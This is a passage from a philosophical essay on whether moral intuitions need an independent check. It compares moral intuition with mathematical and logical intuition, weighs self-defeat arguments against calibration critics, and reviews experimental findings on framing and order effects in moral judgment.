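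The comparison with religion doesn't refute the parity reply, because religious experience may deserve some initial trust, which other evidence could then strengthen or remove. But initial trust would then do little to show which beliefs are true, since a Christian and a Hindu could each be entitled to it for beliefs that can't both be true.

Andreas Mogensen draws a similar conclusion for ethics in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. We rely on our own moral intuitions without first getting evidence that they are reliable. Mogensen argues that it would be arbitrary to trust an intuition in this way merely because it is one's own. So if Anna knows that another person has a moral intuition, she has as much initial reason to believe it as if it were her own. Suppose the transplant seems wrong to Anna and permissible to Carl. They agree about all the facts, neither has reasoned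 badly, and neither has any further argument. Mogensen concludes that both should suspend judgment.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on intuitions that vary between people to picking one thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we don't always have to stop trusting our own eyes when someone reports that things look different to her.

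That seems right about eyes, but it may be less helpful to Anna. If she thinks there is a goldfinch on the fence and Carl thinks it is a leaf, they can walk over to the fence. If they disagree about Transplant in the way Mogensen describes, they can read the case again, but it will probably seem the same to each of them as before.

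## Mathematical and logical intuition as a comparison

Mathematics is a closer comparison for ethics than eyesight is, because two mathematicians who disagree about whether a certain set exists can't settle the question by looking. We can observe that an operation kills a healthy man, but we seem to decide that killing him is wrong by reflection, much as we decide that 2 is a prime number. If mathematics also depends on intuitions that nobody has checked, the calibration argument may be a reason to distrust mathematics as well as ethics, which is more than its supporters want.

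Philosophers call this a *companions in guilt* argument. According to *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, its strength depends on whether the other subject shares the alleged fault and on how much we would lose by giving that subject up. Even a successful argument of this kind doesn't show where the critic went wrong, and a stubborn critic can reject both subjects. Few people would give up mathematics, so the main dispute is whether it shares the fault.

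The obvious reason to deny this is that mathematicians have proofs. Justin Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, replies that a proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. Moral philosophers could do the same by calling act utilitarianism an axiom, adding the facts of Transplant, and proving that the surgeon should operate. Anyone who thinks the operation wrong would reject the axiom rather than accept the conclusion. So we need to ask how mathematicians know that their axioms are true.

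### What a proof checker can certify

The axiom of choice is a standard axiom of set theory, in which mathematicians can express the rest of mathematics. According to the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set that contains exactly one member of each. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with boots and socks. If you have infinitely many pairs of boots, you can take the left boot from each pair. But the two socks in a pair are alike, so with infinitely many pairs of socks, you have no rule for picking one from each. The axiom implies that a set with one sock from each pair exists anyway.

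Some consequences of the axiom of choice seem obviously right, such as that for any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger. The best-known consequence that seems obviously wrong is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces that fit together, without any stretching, into two balls of the original size.

Nobody can prove or refute the axiom of choice from the other standard axioms of set theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel proved in 1935 that the axiom is consistent with the others. Clarke-Doane explains in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that its denial is also consistent with them, provided that they are themselves consistent.

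A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that tests whether each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Given a formal proof of the Banach–Tarski result, a checker can certify that *if* the axiom of choice and the other axioms are true, a ball can be divided into pieces that form two balls of the same size. It can also list the axioms the proof used, but it can't certify that the axiom of choice is true. If one mathematician accepts the axiom and concludes that the ball can be doubled, while another is sure that it can't be and rejects the axiom, both arguments will pass the checker.

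### Gödel's two reasons to accept an axiom

Gödel thought that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". The logician George Boolos wrote that he was by no means convinced that several of the standard axioms do this, though he found at least one of them perfectly clear.

Gödel also allowed a less direct reason to accept an axiom, based on its consequences. Russell had argued in 1907 that we often believe axioms because we can see that their consequences are true, as scientists believe a law because it fits their observations. In a passage that Sharon Berry quotes in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, Gödel says that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that we would have to accept it as we accept a well-established physical theory. The mathematician Avner Ash and Clarke-Doane,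 in *Intuition and Observation*, point out that Russell's method is Rawls's reflective equilibrium if we can revise our judgments about the consequences as well as the axioms.

The test by consequences can sometimes provide a real check. Gödel called an axiom's consequences "verifiable" if we could also prove them without the axiom. An axiom about infinite sets might imply that a certain equation has no solution below a million. Someone could test this by trying every number, without relying on any intuition about infinite sets. If they found a solution, the axiom would fail the test.

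But the axiom of choice can't fail a test of this kind unless the other axioms of set theory fail it too. Gödel's consistency proof implies that any statement of ordinary arithmetic that mathematicians can prove with choice can also be proved from the other axioms alone. So no calculation could count against choice in particular. We can still ask whether its consequences for infinite sets and solid balls seem right, but we have to use intuition to answer.

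### Benacerraf's demand for an explanation

In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know the facts that mathematics seems to describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* describes the difficulty as finding an account of mathematical truth that also makes sense of mathematical knowledge. If "2 is prime" is about a number, it is about something that reflects no light and has no effects on us. Benacerraf complained that comparing mathematical intuition with perception has little content until someone explains how the axioms force themselves on us.

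Hartry Field later restated the problem by asking why mathematicians' beliefs mostly match the mathematical facts, assuming they do. He didn't demand an explanation straight away, but he thought that if one seemed impossible in principle, this would undermine our mathematical beliefs, however plausible they had seemed at first.

Some philosophers think evolution can explain why our beliefs match the facts in arithmetic but not in ethics. Richard Joyce argues that we can't understand how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors unless we assume that it is true. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, imagines two creatures behind some bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. The creature who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays put, and the one who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten. But we can explain this with some logic and the fact that there was a lion on the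 left and a different lion on the right, without any facts about numbers. Critics objected that facts about lions don't explain why the belief is useful in general. Clarke-Doane suggests replacing the fact about lions with a more general logical principle, but concedes that knowledge of such principles may be as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic.

Gilbert Harman's contrast between mathematics and morality looks better. Physicists use mathematics to explain their observations, while nobody seems to need moral principles for that. Clarke-Doane (2015) argues in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* that philosophers have misunderstood what this contrast shows because they confuse *justifying* a set of beliefs with *explaining their reliability*. We justify our beliefs about numbers by giving an argument for them, and the success of physics may provide one. To explain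 their reliability, we have to say how those beliefs came to match the facts, which the success of physics doesn't tell us.

So Harman's contrast gives some of mathematics, but not all of it, a kind of support that ethics lacks. W. V. Quine, who developed the argument from science, dismissed the higher parts of set theory as "mathematical recreation" because science doesn't need them.

Clarke-Doane argues that ethics does no worse than mathematics on reliability, and perhaps better. "Osama bin Laden is wicked" is at least about a man who could affect us, unlike the number in "2 is prime." One test of reliability is whether our beliefs would have been different if the facts had been. Philosophers usually think that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, couldn't have been different, so this test doesn't count against either kind of belief. Another test is whether we could easily have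 had false beliefs. If evolution made it almost inevitable that people would think it bad to kill their children, and if killing them is necessarily bad, then we couldn't easily have been wrong about it.

Clarke-Doane's answers assume that our basic moral beliefs are true. He defends the assumption by pointing out that scientists who explain why eyesight is reliable also assume that we mostly see what is there. This is a fair reply to someone who grants that our moral beliefs are true and asks how we came to have true ones. But a philosopher in Gilead could give the same explanation of Gilead's moral beliefs, if people there were bound to hold them, so the explanation wouldn't help anyone trying to find out which moral beliefs are true.

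### Whether mathematicians share their data

Ash and Clarke-Doane think mathematics differs from science even in how people justify their beliefs. Astronomers who believe in dark matter and those who would rather change the law of gravity are trying to explain the same observations. But mathematicians who disagree about an axiom often disagree about the intuitions it is supposed to fit. The axiom of foundation, for example, rules out sets that contain themselves. Some set theorists find such sets pathological, while others see nothing wrong with them.

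Mathematicians disagree even about simple arithmetic. Edward Nelson distrusted mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it, the next number does too, then every whole number has it. Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has another one after it.

Clarke-Doane argues against dismissing these people as a tiny minority. He says we should count only people who have a view about which axioms are true, and most mathematicians don't, because they can do their work by asking what follows from the axioms they were taught. Ash and Clarke-Doane add that a majority wouldn't prove much, since people's intuitions about sets often seem to depend on where they went to graduate school. They also note that heretics like Nelson, unlike a color-blind scientist, don't accept that they are missing something their colleagues can see.

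Physicists disagree about foundations too, but Ash and Clarke-Doane note that these disputes are about how to explain the experimental results, and that physicists agree on what the results were. When Max Tegmark asked participants at a workshop on quantum mechanics which interpretation they favored, thirteen chose the Copenhagen interpretation, eight chose many worlds, nine chose something else, and eighteen chose none or were undecided.

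This is good evidence that set theory resembles ethics, but it puts the two on a par by making set theory look worse. The case is weaker for elementary arithmetic. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that 7 is prime, or that burning babies for fun is wrong, apart from philosophers who think all claims of that kind are false. But someone who doubts that 7 is prime can try to arrange seven pebbles in two or more equal rows, with more than one pebble in each. Clarke-Doane could answer, as he does about the lions, that this is a fact about pebbles and not about numbers. Still, the test could have gone against our arithmetic, and it is hard to think of a similar test for our moral beliefs.

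### Why coherence may be enough in mathematics

Berry thinks that mathematicians have a promising answer to Benacerraf which moral philosophers can't copy. Mathematicians are free to study almost any structure they can coherently describe. They could study the whole numbers without 17, as long as they made up new answers for the sums that used to come to 17, and their results would be just as true as ordinary arithmetic. So we need to explain only how mathematicians avoid incoherent descriptions and work out what follows from coherent ones, not how they found the one correct structure.

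Mathematicians still can't believe whatever they like. Berry thinks that once they have fully described the ordinary whole numbers, there is a right answer to whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

As the example of Gilead suggested, coherence isn't enough in ethics. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of our attitudes. They hold that two communities that disagree about whether an act is permissible are disagreeing about the same claim, unlike two people who argue about whether "the coin" is heavy when each means the coin in his own pocket. A moral realist therefore has to explain how we picked the right morality out of all the coherent ones.

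Berry still has to explain how people recognize coherence, and suggests that they learn it from ordinary objects. If something actually happens, it must be coherent. If something never happens, whatever objects are involved, the best explanation may be that it is incoherent. For example, an ice cream stand with three toppings, each of which a customer can take or leave, offers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. Someone who thought that nine customers could all choose different combinations would never see it happen. Nor would she ever see a ninth result from tossing three coins. She could suppose that a separate law of nature prevents each of these things, but it would be much simpler to conclude that there is no ninth combination.

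People could infer general principles from many such cases and apply them to infinite collections that nobody can inspect. Berry compares this to drawing conclusions about birds in Canada after seeing only birds in New Mexico. We should be less confident about the Canadian birds, and mathematicians are often less confident about very large infinite sets.

If this is right, ordinary objects provide a partial check on mathematical intuition, of the extrapolative kind Weinberg and colleagues describe. Some followers of Kant hope to do something similar for ethics by showing that immoral principles are incoherent in practice, so a murderer's reasoning would contain a kind of contradiction. Berry finds this much more controversial than the corresponding view of mathematics, but claims only that the mathematical program looks more promising, and allows that someone might find a different explanation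 of moral knowledge.

### If many set theories are true

In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Mark Balaguer answers Benacerraf with full-blooded platonism, the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Geometry provides a model for this view. Euclid's parallel postulate is true of lines in Euclidean space and false of lines in hyperbolic space, and pure mathematicians don't argue about which lines are the real ones. Similarly, the axiom of choice could be true of some sets and false of others. If mathematicians had rejected choice, they would still have been right, but about different sets. Their accuracy would be no coincidence, and they would not need to calibrate their intuitions about choice.

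Ash and Clarke-Doane consider extending pluralism to ethics. Ethics would then have a utilitarian "ought" and a deontological "ought", which forbids some acts even when they do the most good. In Transplant, it would be true that the surgeon ought(utilitarian) to operate and that she ought(deontological) not to, but she can't do both. If she asks which "ought" to follow, the answer is that she ought(utilitarian) to follow the utilitarian one and ought(deontological) to follow the deontological one. Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that she could know all the moral facts and still not have settled what to do.

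Clarke-Doane says that pluralism can explain mathematical knowledge but can't settle practical questions. In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, a review of Clarke-Doane's book, Berry doubts that this problem arises. Berry suggests that someone who fully accepts that she ought to refuse is no longer wondering whether to refuse. If hearing about another community's "ought" makes her hesitate, she is reconsidering what she really ought to do. Berry also asks why making a choice should commit a person to thinking that it fits the facts better than the alternatives.

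A pluralist surgeon may still be able to make up her mind. But if someone else decided to operate, she couldn't say he had got the moral facts wrong. Most people who think the surgeon may not operate believe those who disagree are mistaken, so they can't use pluralism to explain why their own intuition is accurate.

### Checking the rules of logic

Proofs and calculations depend on rules of inference, and so does any argument about whether a source is reliable. A basic rule is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". In a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises of this kind but asks Achilles why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but asks the same question, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and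 so on forever. The usual moral is that at some point we have to follow a rule, because adding it to our premises won't get us to the conclusion.

Suppose we try to prove that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood:

1. Suppose that P and "if P then Q" are both true.
2. If P and "if P then Q" are both true, then Q is true.
3. So Q is true.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by modus ponens. Philosophers call an argument like this *rule-circular*. It uses modus ponens to reach its conclusion, but it doesn't assume as a premise that modus ponens is reliable.

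As the philosopher Susan Haack pointed out in the 1970s, someone can defend a bad rule in the same way. Consider the rule that lets us infer P from Q and "if P then Q". If it has rained, the grass is wet, but we can't infer from wet grass that it has rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. A person who trusts this rule can still argue for it:

1. Suppose that Q and "if P then Q" are both true.
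2. Then if P is true, Q is true.
3. Q is true.
4. So P is true.

The last step uses the bad rule. Like the crystal-ball gazer's record, this defence will convince only someone who already trusts the source.

We can check one person's reasoning against another's, and we can reject a rule of inference when it leads from something we know to be true to something we know to be false. But rejecting the rule for that reason is itself an inference. Even to calibrate a thermometer, we have to infer its error from its reading and the known temperature. So nobody could check our whole ability to reason without using some of it.

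Some logicians deny that every claim of the form "P or not P" is a logical truth, and others accept that contradictions are logically possible, so we can't avoid the problem by saying that logic is beyond dispute. Explaining our logical beliefs doesn't help either. Clarke-Doane notes that every logical truth follows trivially from any explanation, including the explanation of why we believe it. This doesn't show that we are reliable about logic.

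### Which demand survives

Logic is a counterexample to the demand that *every* source of justification must first pass an independent check, because any check requires drawing inferences. If the demand held, nobody would be justified in inferring anything, including the conclusion of the calibration argument from its premises. Eyesight is a weaker counterexample because we can use touch to check what we see.

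A critic could demand an independent check only for sources we can do without. That would exempt inference, which nobody can stop using, but not the axiom of choice, since a mathematician who doubts it can write "assuming choice" above a theorem and keep working. A moral philosopher can likewise write "assuming that the surgeon may not operate", but the surgeon has to decide whether to operate. The narrower demand is therefore harder to follow in ethics than in set theory, though this doesn't make the surgeon's intuition any more likely to be accurate.

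The comparison also doesn't answer Field's demand, since he asks for the prospect of an explanation rather than an independent check. Berry has at least sketched such an explanation for mathematics. A moral realist who wants to use mathematics as a companion in guilt has to show that Berry's sketch fails or offer an equally promising one for ethics. Until then, the best comparison for moral intuition is probably intuition about the part of set theory that science doesn't need and calculation can't test, and some mathematicians are skeptical about that part too.

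## Whether rejecting all intuitions defeats itself

People who demand an independent check on intuition usually have a reason for the demand, and the reason often looks like another intuition. It seems absurd that Roxanne could find out that her fuel gauge works just by reading it, and it seems sensible to point a telescope at a tower before trusting it about the moon. Critics conclude from such cases that an unchecked source can't justify a belief. But nobody has checked our intuitions about which beliefs are justified, so the critics seem to fail their own test:

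1. A source justifies a belief only if someone has independently checked it.
2. Critics believe step 1 because it seems right to them, or because it fits cases that do.
3. Nobody has independently checked intuition.
4. So if step 1 is true, the critics aren't justified in believing it.

The critics can't easily deny step 3, since it is their own complaint. Anyone who accepts the argument has to stop using step 1 as a reason to give up moral intuitions. Step 1 could still be true, because a claim can be true even if nobody is justified in believing it.

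### Bealer's three arguments

George Bealer gave three arguments of this kind in *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, a 1992 symposium with P. F. Strawson. He was arguing against empiricism, by which he meant the view that a person's only evidence is her experiences and observations.

Bealer's first argument is about starting points, the classifications people need before they can build a theory, such as what counts as an observation or a simple explanation. An empiricist who counts sight as observation but not memory can't have learned this by observing. He thinks she relies on intuition. She could reply that intuition helps her think of her theory but plays no part in justifying it.

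Bealer then asks whether intuitions about starting points, such as what counts as an observation or a contradiction, are reliable. If they aren't, an empiricist who relies on them will have a theory that contains their errors, and she will be unable to find them. Someone with astigmatism can discover that he misjudges shapes, because his other senses and the rest of his vision are mostly accurate. But someone who is wrong about starting points has no sound judgments to correct himself with. If the intuitions are reliable, whatever makes them so should also make our intuitions about evidence reliable. Bealer thinks we have many intuitions that intuitions are evidence, so empiricism, which denies this, would be false.

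Critics who demand calibration need starting points too. Cummins and Irikefe disagree about whether a check still counts if it relies on a source that itself needs calibrating, and no empirical test will settle that. But the last step of Bealer's argument is weaker. Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, points out that empiricists often don't find it intuitive that intuitions are evidence, and that intuition seems mysterious to them. Bealer also assumes that if we are reliable about what counts as an observation, we are reliable about what counts as evidence. That assumption needs support, just as we would need a reason to think that a telescope accurate about a tower is also accurate about the moon.

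Bealer's second argument compares empiricism with *visualism*, an invented view on which only visual experience is evidence. Visualists arbitrarily exclude touch, and Bealer asks why excluding intuition is any less arbitrary. We reject tea-leaf reading because one person's readings conflict with each other, different people's readings don't match, and the predictions fail. Bealer thinks intuition does much better. People's intuitions sometimes conflict, but a more careful description usually removes the conflict. For example, there seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, but also equally many, since we can pair them off one to one. Both are right, in different senses of "fewer". A more careful description won't help Anna and Carl, however, because they already agree on every detail of Transplant.

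Another way to challenge a source is to test it against other evidence. For example, people in some country might treat a ruler's pronouncements as evidence, while the ruler avoids saying anything they can test directly. Bealer says they could build the best theory they can from their other evidence and check whether the ruler is reliable according to that theory. But a visualist could use the same method against touch. Bealer therefore allows it only against sources that intuitively are less basic than the evidence used to challenge them, and he thinks intuition is as basic as experience. Casullo replies that the ruler's subjects might find it intuitive that his word is as basic as their eyesight. They could then protect his word the same way Bealer protects intuition.

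The third argument is about terms of appraisal, such as "justified" and "evidence". Bealer aims it at empiricists who follow Quine. They hold that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest overall explanation of our observations, and that the natural sciences provide this explanation. But the simplest statement of the natural sciences doesn't contain the word "justified", so it doesn't contain the empiricists' claim about which theories are justified. They can't add a definition of the word, because they think science doesn't need statements of definition either. Their view is therefore unjustified by their own standard. Bealer thinks a view that counts both experiences and intuitions as evidence can meet its own standard, because philosophy would then belong to the best overall theory.

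Casullo sets this argument aside because most empiricists now reject Quine's narrow picture of what science contains. Calibration critics needn't accept that picture either, so Bealer's first argument is the most useful against them.

### Pust on intuitions that explain nothing

Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, answers critics who accept only beliefs that help to explain what people observe or judge. According to their principle, which he finds in Gilbert Harman's work, a person's only justified beliefs are those about which judgments she makes and those that belong to the best explanation of why she makes them.

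Harman applied this to a case much like Transplant. If a physicist reports seeing the trace of a particle, the best explanation may be that there was a particle. But Harman thought we can explain someone's judgment that the surgeon acts wrongly by citing that person's upbringing and moral principles, without supposing that the act really is wrong.

Pust applies Harman's principle to itself. The principle is a claim about when beliefs are justified, and its truth doesn't seem to explain why anyone judges anything. Alvin Goldman, for instance, has suggested that we judge whether a belief is justified by comparing how the person formed it with a mental list of good and bad methods. If so, we would make the same judgments whether or not the list was right. So if Harman's principle is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Pust adds that the only way to argue for the principle is from intuitions,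 either about the principle itself or about particular cases of justified belief, which the principle rules out as evidence.

This is a strong objection to Harman's principle, since it is hard to see how the principle could ever pass its own test. The demand for calibration is slightly less vulnerable, because it fails its own test only as long as nobody has found an independent check on intuitions about justification.

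### Huemer on what beliefs are based on

Huemer's version of the argument, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, starts with a man called Henry, who understands excellent arguments for evolution but refuses to believe it. He accepts the theory only when his tarot reader tells him it is true. He had good reasons all along, but his belief is unjustified because he doesn't hold it for those reasons.

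Huemer then claims that almost all our beliefs are based on how things seem to us. The exceptions he gives in *Evidence Is Seemings* include blind faith and wishful thinking. So if seemings can't justify beliefs, hardly any of our beliefs are justified, and neither is anyone's belief that seemings can't justify beliefs.

A critic might say that a seeming can justify a belief only if someone has checked its source. Huemer replies to such restrictions that the extra condition has to affect what people believe. If Anna would trust her eyes just as much without a check, her belief is based on the seeming alone, which the critic says isn't enough.

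This requirement seems too strict. The child who reads the kitchen thermometer bases her belief that the room is at 20 degrees on the reading. If the manufacturer's test matters, that may be because it makes the reading a good basis for her belief, even though she knows nothing about the test. A critic can say the same about checks on seemings.

Huemer's argument also supports less than his full principle, which says that appearances always provide justification unless there is a defeater. According to the blog post *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), he first concludes that there are justified beliefs only if appearances *sometimes* provide justification. To get from "sometimes" to "always", he has to show that there is no relevant difference between the appearances that justify and the rest. Mizrahi, in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, doubts that the argument favors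 Huemer's principle at all, because philosophers can construct similar arguments for rival theories.

BonJour asked Huemer for a reason to think that beliefs based on seemings are likely to be true. Huemer replied that there seems to him to be a table here, and there is one, and that 2 + 2 seems to him to equal 4, and it does. Roxanne checked her gauge the same way, by using its own readings to confirm that it was accurate. Huemer thinks it would be unfair to demand an argument that doesn't rely on his own principle, since even the correct theory of justification might not be able to meet that demand. That may be right, but we still have no independent reason to think that seemings are mostly accurate.

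### When both sides lose

Silva (2015), in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, considers the argument that intuition doesn't justify beliefs because a source must be reliable to do so, and intuition isn't. If our only reason to accept the reliability requirement is that it is intuitive, the argument defeats itself. But showing that it does may not be enough to save intuition.

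But if we have good reason to think that intuition is unreliable, and nothing outweighs that reason, we aren't justified in treating intuition as evidence, just as someone with good reason to think that a demon controls her experiences isn't justified in trusting her eyes. Pointing out that the critic's argument defeats itself doesn't remove the reason to doubt intuition. Silva concludes that both sides could be unjustified, defenders in believing that intuition is a source of evidence and critics in believing that it isn't.

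This result helps critics who can show that intuitions are often wrong, but not those who argue only that intuitions lack an independent check, since that isn't evidence of error.

### Borrowing intuition in order to reject it

Cummins and William Lycan suggested another reply to Pust. A critic doesn't have to trust intuition herself. She can assume for the sake of argument that it justifies beliefs and show that the assumption leads to trouble. Pust sets out the reply using Harman's principle, but a calibration critic could argue in the same way:

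1. Suppose that we are justified in believing whatever is intuitive.
2. It is intuitive that unchecked sources don't justify beliefs.
3. So we are justified in believing that unchecked sources don't justify beliefs.
4. Intuition is an unchecked source.
5. So we are justified in believing that intuition doesn't justify beliefs.

If this argument works, defenders of intuition have to explain how intuition can justify the belief that intuition justifies nothing. The critic doesn't need her own view about justification to make the argument.

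Pust replies that Harman's principle isn't intuitive. This reply is less convincing against the demand for a check, which many people find intuitive when they think about Roxanne. His other reply works better here. An intuition justifies a belief only if nothing defeats it, and step 2 conflicts with many other intuitions. It also seems that the child can learn the temperature from her thermometer, and that people could see cups on tables before anyone had tested anyone's eyesight.

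Set theory provides a precedent for using some intuitions to reject another. It seems obvious that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. This principle implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, but such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Logicians rejected the principle by relying on other intuitions, such as that a contradiction can't be true. They went on trusting other intuitions, even though the rejected principle still seems true to many people who know the proof. Similarly, the critic's argument may show that some of our intuitions about justification are wrong, and the demand for a check could be one of them.

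### Rejecting only moral intuitions

A critic can avoid most of these problems by rejecting moral intuitions while keeping those about logic and evidence. She doesn't need a view about Transplant to decide what counts as a check. Pust allows for this selective skepticism, provided that the critic's reasons don't count equally against intuitions about justification. Bealer does too. He says that if moral intuitions conflict widely, at most "evaluative intuitions" would lose their status as evidence, and that emotions and desires might help to explain the conflict. He isn't sure that we have genuine intuitions about what is right or wrong. His example of a vivid intuition is that if I should never lie, then it isn't the case that I should sometimes lie, which leaves open whether lying is wrong.

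The critic still has to explain why she draws the line there. Huemer mocks arbitrary lines by describing a theory on which the only appearance that justifies anything is the appearance that the theory itself is true.

The critic might say that moral intuitions come from a different psychological process than other intuitions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition assumes that the intuitions philosophers use are all of one kind, but Casullo thinks only empirical research could show whether different types of intuition share a process. If moral intuitions did have their own process, she would still need a reason to think it was the less accurate one.

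Silva expects that disagreement, which might look like a better reason, would also count against intuitions about justification. Epistemologists disagree, for example, about Norman the clairvoyant and about Cohen's KR principle.

If the critic keeps only the strongest and most widely shared intuitions, she will probably have to keep some moral ones. Bergmann puts the intuition that some horrifically evil acts are wrong in the same group as our intuitions against radical skepticism about perception and memory. He ranks the intuition that an accidentally true belief isn't knowledge slightly lower. The demand for an independent check is more controversial than any of these intuitions.

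A calibration critic would most naturally distinguish intuitions we can check from those we can't. If Berry is right, we can partly check logical intuitions against ordinary objects. We can also check some intuitions about evidence. Roxanne's method seems like a bad way to test a gauge, and we could confirm this by using a dipstick to show that a stuck gauge can pass the test.

But this kind of check measures only how often a method leads to false beliefs. Two philosophers could agree about the error rate of every method and still disagree about whether an accurate but untested thermometer justifies the child in believing that the room is at 20 degrees. Testing more thermometers wouldn't settle their disagreement, much as agreeing about who lives and who dies in Transplant doesn't settle whether the surgeon acts wrongly. So a critic who keeps only the intuitions we can check has to give up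 her own main premise along with the moral intuitions.

She could instead offer the demand as practical advice that people who want to avoid false beliefs should check their sources when they can. Experience supports this advice, and she wouldn't need intuitions about justification to defend it. But it doesn't tell us what to do about a source we can't check. To argue from it that we should give up moral intuitions, she would have to show that they lead people into error more often than the intuitions she wants to keep.

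## When evidence of error makes an independent check necessary

Someone with evidence that moral intuitions often go wrong can demand an independent check without relying on the general claim that unchecked sources can't justify beliefs. Suppose the child looks at the kitchen thermometer three times in a minute, and it reads 20, 26 and then 17 degrees. She may have been right to trust it before, even without proof that it was accurate. Now she has a defeater, and she can't remove it by taking a fourth reading, which would be the kind of circularity Bergmann calls malignant. She needs another thermometer, or some other way to tell how warm the room is.

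She noticed the problem without knowing the real temperature, because a room can't be both 20 and 26 degrees. Critics of moral intuition have no agreed list of moral truths to score people against, so they look for inconsistencies too.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong bases his case on *framing effects*, in which people judge an act differently because of how someone describes it or what they read just before it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his 2008 argument, which runs roughly as follows:

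1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they aren't justified without confirmation from other beliefs.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects them in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions aren't justified without confirmation from other beliefs.

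This requires less than calibration does, because the other beliefs can be moral ones. Anna could confirm her verdict on Transplant by inferring it from the principle that doctors must not kill their patients. But if she accepts the principle only because it seems right, and framing also affects that kind of intuition, she must confirm the principle too.

In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong extended the argument to all moral beliefs. *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann 2017) describes his example. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California. If you know nothing else about the wine in your glass, you should be 60% confident that it is Californian. If you learn that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, you should be much less confident. Likewise, he argues, someone who knows that a large share of moral beliefs are false should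 think that any one of hers has a large chance of being false, unless she has evidence that it belongs to a more accurate group. If she has such evidence, her belief depends on it and is no longer justified on its own.

Demaree-Cotton rejects the last step. Anna may have to know that framing effects are weak before she can trust her intuition, but she can't infer from their weakness that the operation is wrong. What she knows about framing removes a reason for doubt, but her intuition is still what justifies her belief. Hermann objects that the studies show at most what interferes with accurate moral judgment, not how many moral beliefs are false. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the argument about wine, which needs an estimate of how many are false.

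### What the experiments found

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that was expected to kill 600. Some chose between a program that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first program. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% picked the certain option when they read about lives saved, but only 22% did when they read about deaths.

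Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. For a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, a version of Thomson's bystander case in which someone can divert a boxcar from five people to one. The other was either Push, in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it.

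| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

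Ratings of Switch moved the most, from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. Only 24% of people who saw Switch first rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

Philosophers showed order effects about as large as non-philosophers did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign of smaller effects among specialists in ethics, or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases. The researchers told half the participants to reflect and consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but order affected their answers just as much. The philosophers also did no better on versions of Tversky and Kahneman's problem. 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when the options mentioned lives saved.

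Philosophers' general principles may be more stable. The 2012 study had suggested that the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the follow-up, about the same share accepted it whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%).

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether positive or negative wording changes moral judgments. In experiments that showed each wording to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish large effects more often than small ones reduced the estimate to 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. The estimate covers only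 wording, and order effects could be larger or smaller.

### How much error a shift reveals

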